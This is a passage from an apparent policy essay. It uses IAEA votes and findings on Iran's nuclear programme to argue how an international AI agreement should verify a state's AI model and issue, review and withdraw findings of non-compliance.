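Grossi told the Board on 18 November that Iran had still provided neither information nor access, and he proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Russia and China joined Iran in stating that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had assurances against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Accounts of the November meeting describe rival statements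 but no vote on Iran.

An AI agreement could create the same fear. Testers who visit B's data centres to run a model would learn where B keeps its chips and how it protects them. The agreement should bar A from using this knowledge for attacks or espionage, and the testers should come from states that have little use for it.

### Did better evidence move third states?

The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and twice reported it to the Security Council:

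| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

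Two of the 35 members did not vote in June 2025, DW reported. In September 2026, one member did not vote because it was behind on its payments.

Both the finding and the referral won fewer votes in the second round than in the first, despite the inspectors' samples. In 2005 the Board had acted mainly on years of undeclared nuclear work, much of which Iran had admitted, rather than on foreign documents. An admission by the accused is better evidence than any sample, and Iran made none in 2025.

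Russia and China changed position the most. They abstained in 2005 and voted to report Iran in 2006, after agreeing with the Western powers that the Security Council would wait until March before acting. By 2025 Russia was using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, and China was buying most of Iran's oil. Burkina Faso and Niger, the other two opponents in the second round, both had military governments that had turned from France towards Russia. The four sponsors likewise had allies who would have found it awkward to vote against them.

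Governments can also accept the evidence and reject the response. Russia and China have raised objections that do not depend on who put uranium at Turquzabad. Russia opposed the November 2025 resolution, arguing that nothing in Grossi's report called for one (Russian Federation, 2025). In September 2026 Russia and China objected that the referral lacked a legal basis and would politicise a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

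Some third states did change position, however. The Board's membership changes only at the agency's yearly conference in late September, so the same 35 governments voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Votes in favour rose from 19 to 21 to 23, and abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8, while three members voted against each time. The IAEA published nothing important about the old particles in those ten months, but Iran kept inspectors out throughout, which any government could confirm without a laboratory. That refusal may have changed some votes, as may American pressure or the war, but four governments are too few to tell the causes apart.

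The Security Council is unlikely to act on the referral because Russia and China can veto any measure. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, both voted in favor, and the Council later imposed a series of sanctions. Under an AI agreement, A should therefore find out which governments would block a response before it reveals its secrets to convince the others.

An issuing body could learn more about what its members believe by holding separate votes on the facts and the response. Alliances would still affect the vote on the facts, but a government that doubted only the response could show that in its votes.

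### Choices for an issuing body

The wording of a finding should separate claims that need different amounts of proof. A could easily lump together four claims about B's model:

1. The model solved 68 of A's 120 tasks.
2. It can solve more than half of all tasks of that type.
3. B refused a joint test.
4. B knew that the model was over the limit.

Witnesses can confirm the first and third claims. The second needs a statistical argument, and the fourth probably needs intelligence. A finding limited to the first three would still stand if A's informant was wrong.

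Each claim should have its own confidence level, preferably as a number, because a phrase like "credible evidence" would let each government assume whatever number suits it. If A began with no view of the model's ability, a score of 68 out of 120 would make it about 93% likely that the model's true success rate is above half. That figure accounts only for chance, so A should lower it to allow for faulty tasks. If A settles on 80%, readers can expect about two in ten such findings to be wrong.

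The issuing body should publish any dissent by its technical staff. The Board records its members' votes, but the agency's inspectors produce a single report, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them doubted the account of Marivan. The one analyst who suspected the Niger letters said so in internal e-mails. Staff should be able to dissent anonymously, because few will do so otherwise.

A finding also needs a review date. The June 2025 resolution specified what Iran had to do to close the matter, but not when the Board would look at the evidence again. A finding about an AI model should probably come up for review within six months, since the model may be out of use by then. Automatic expiry would reward stalling, since Iran could have escaped the 2025 finding by keeping inspectors out. A better rule would let the finding lapse on the review date only if the accused had allowed the agreed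 tests.

Finally, the issuing body needs a way to withdraw a mistaken finding, and it should not use the same words for a mistake as for a breach that the accused has put right. The IAEA's labels have caused this kind of confusion. It describes the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as "no longer outstanding" but insists that this doesn't mean they are resolved, while Iran cites the label as proof that the agency is reopening closed files. An AI agreement could call a finding "remedied" when B had broken the limit and then complied, and "withdrawn" when the evidence had failed, for example because a corrected score was 60 or lower. B should be able to ask for withdrawal whenever it has new evidence, and someone other than A's testers should decide. If the finding is withdrawn, the sanctions based on it should end by a fixed date, and A should announce the correction to every government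 that received the accusation.
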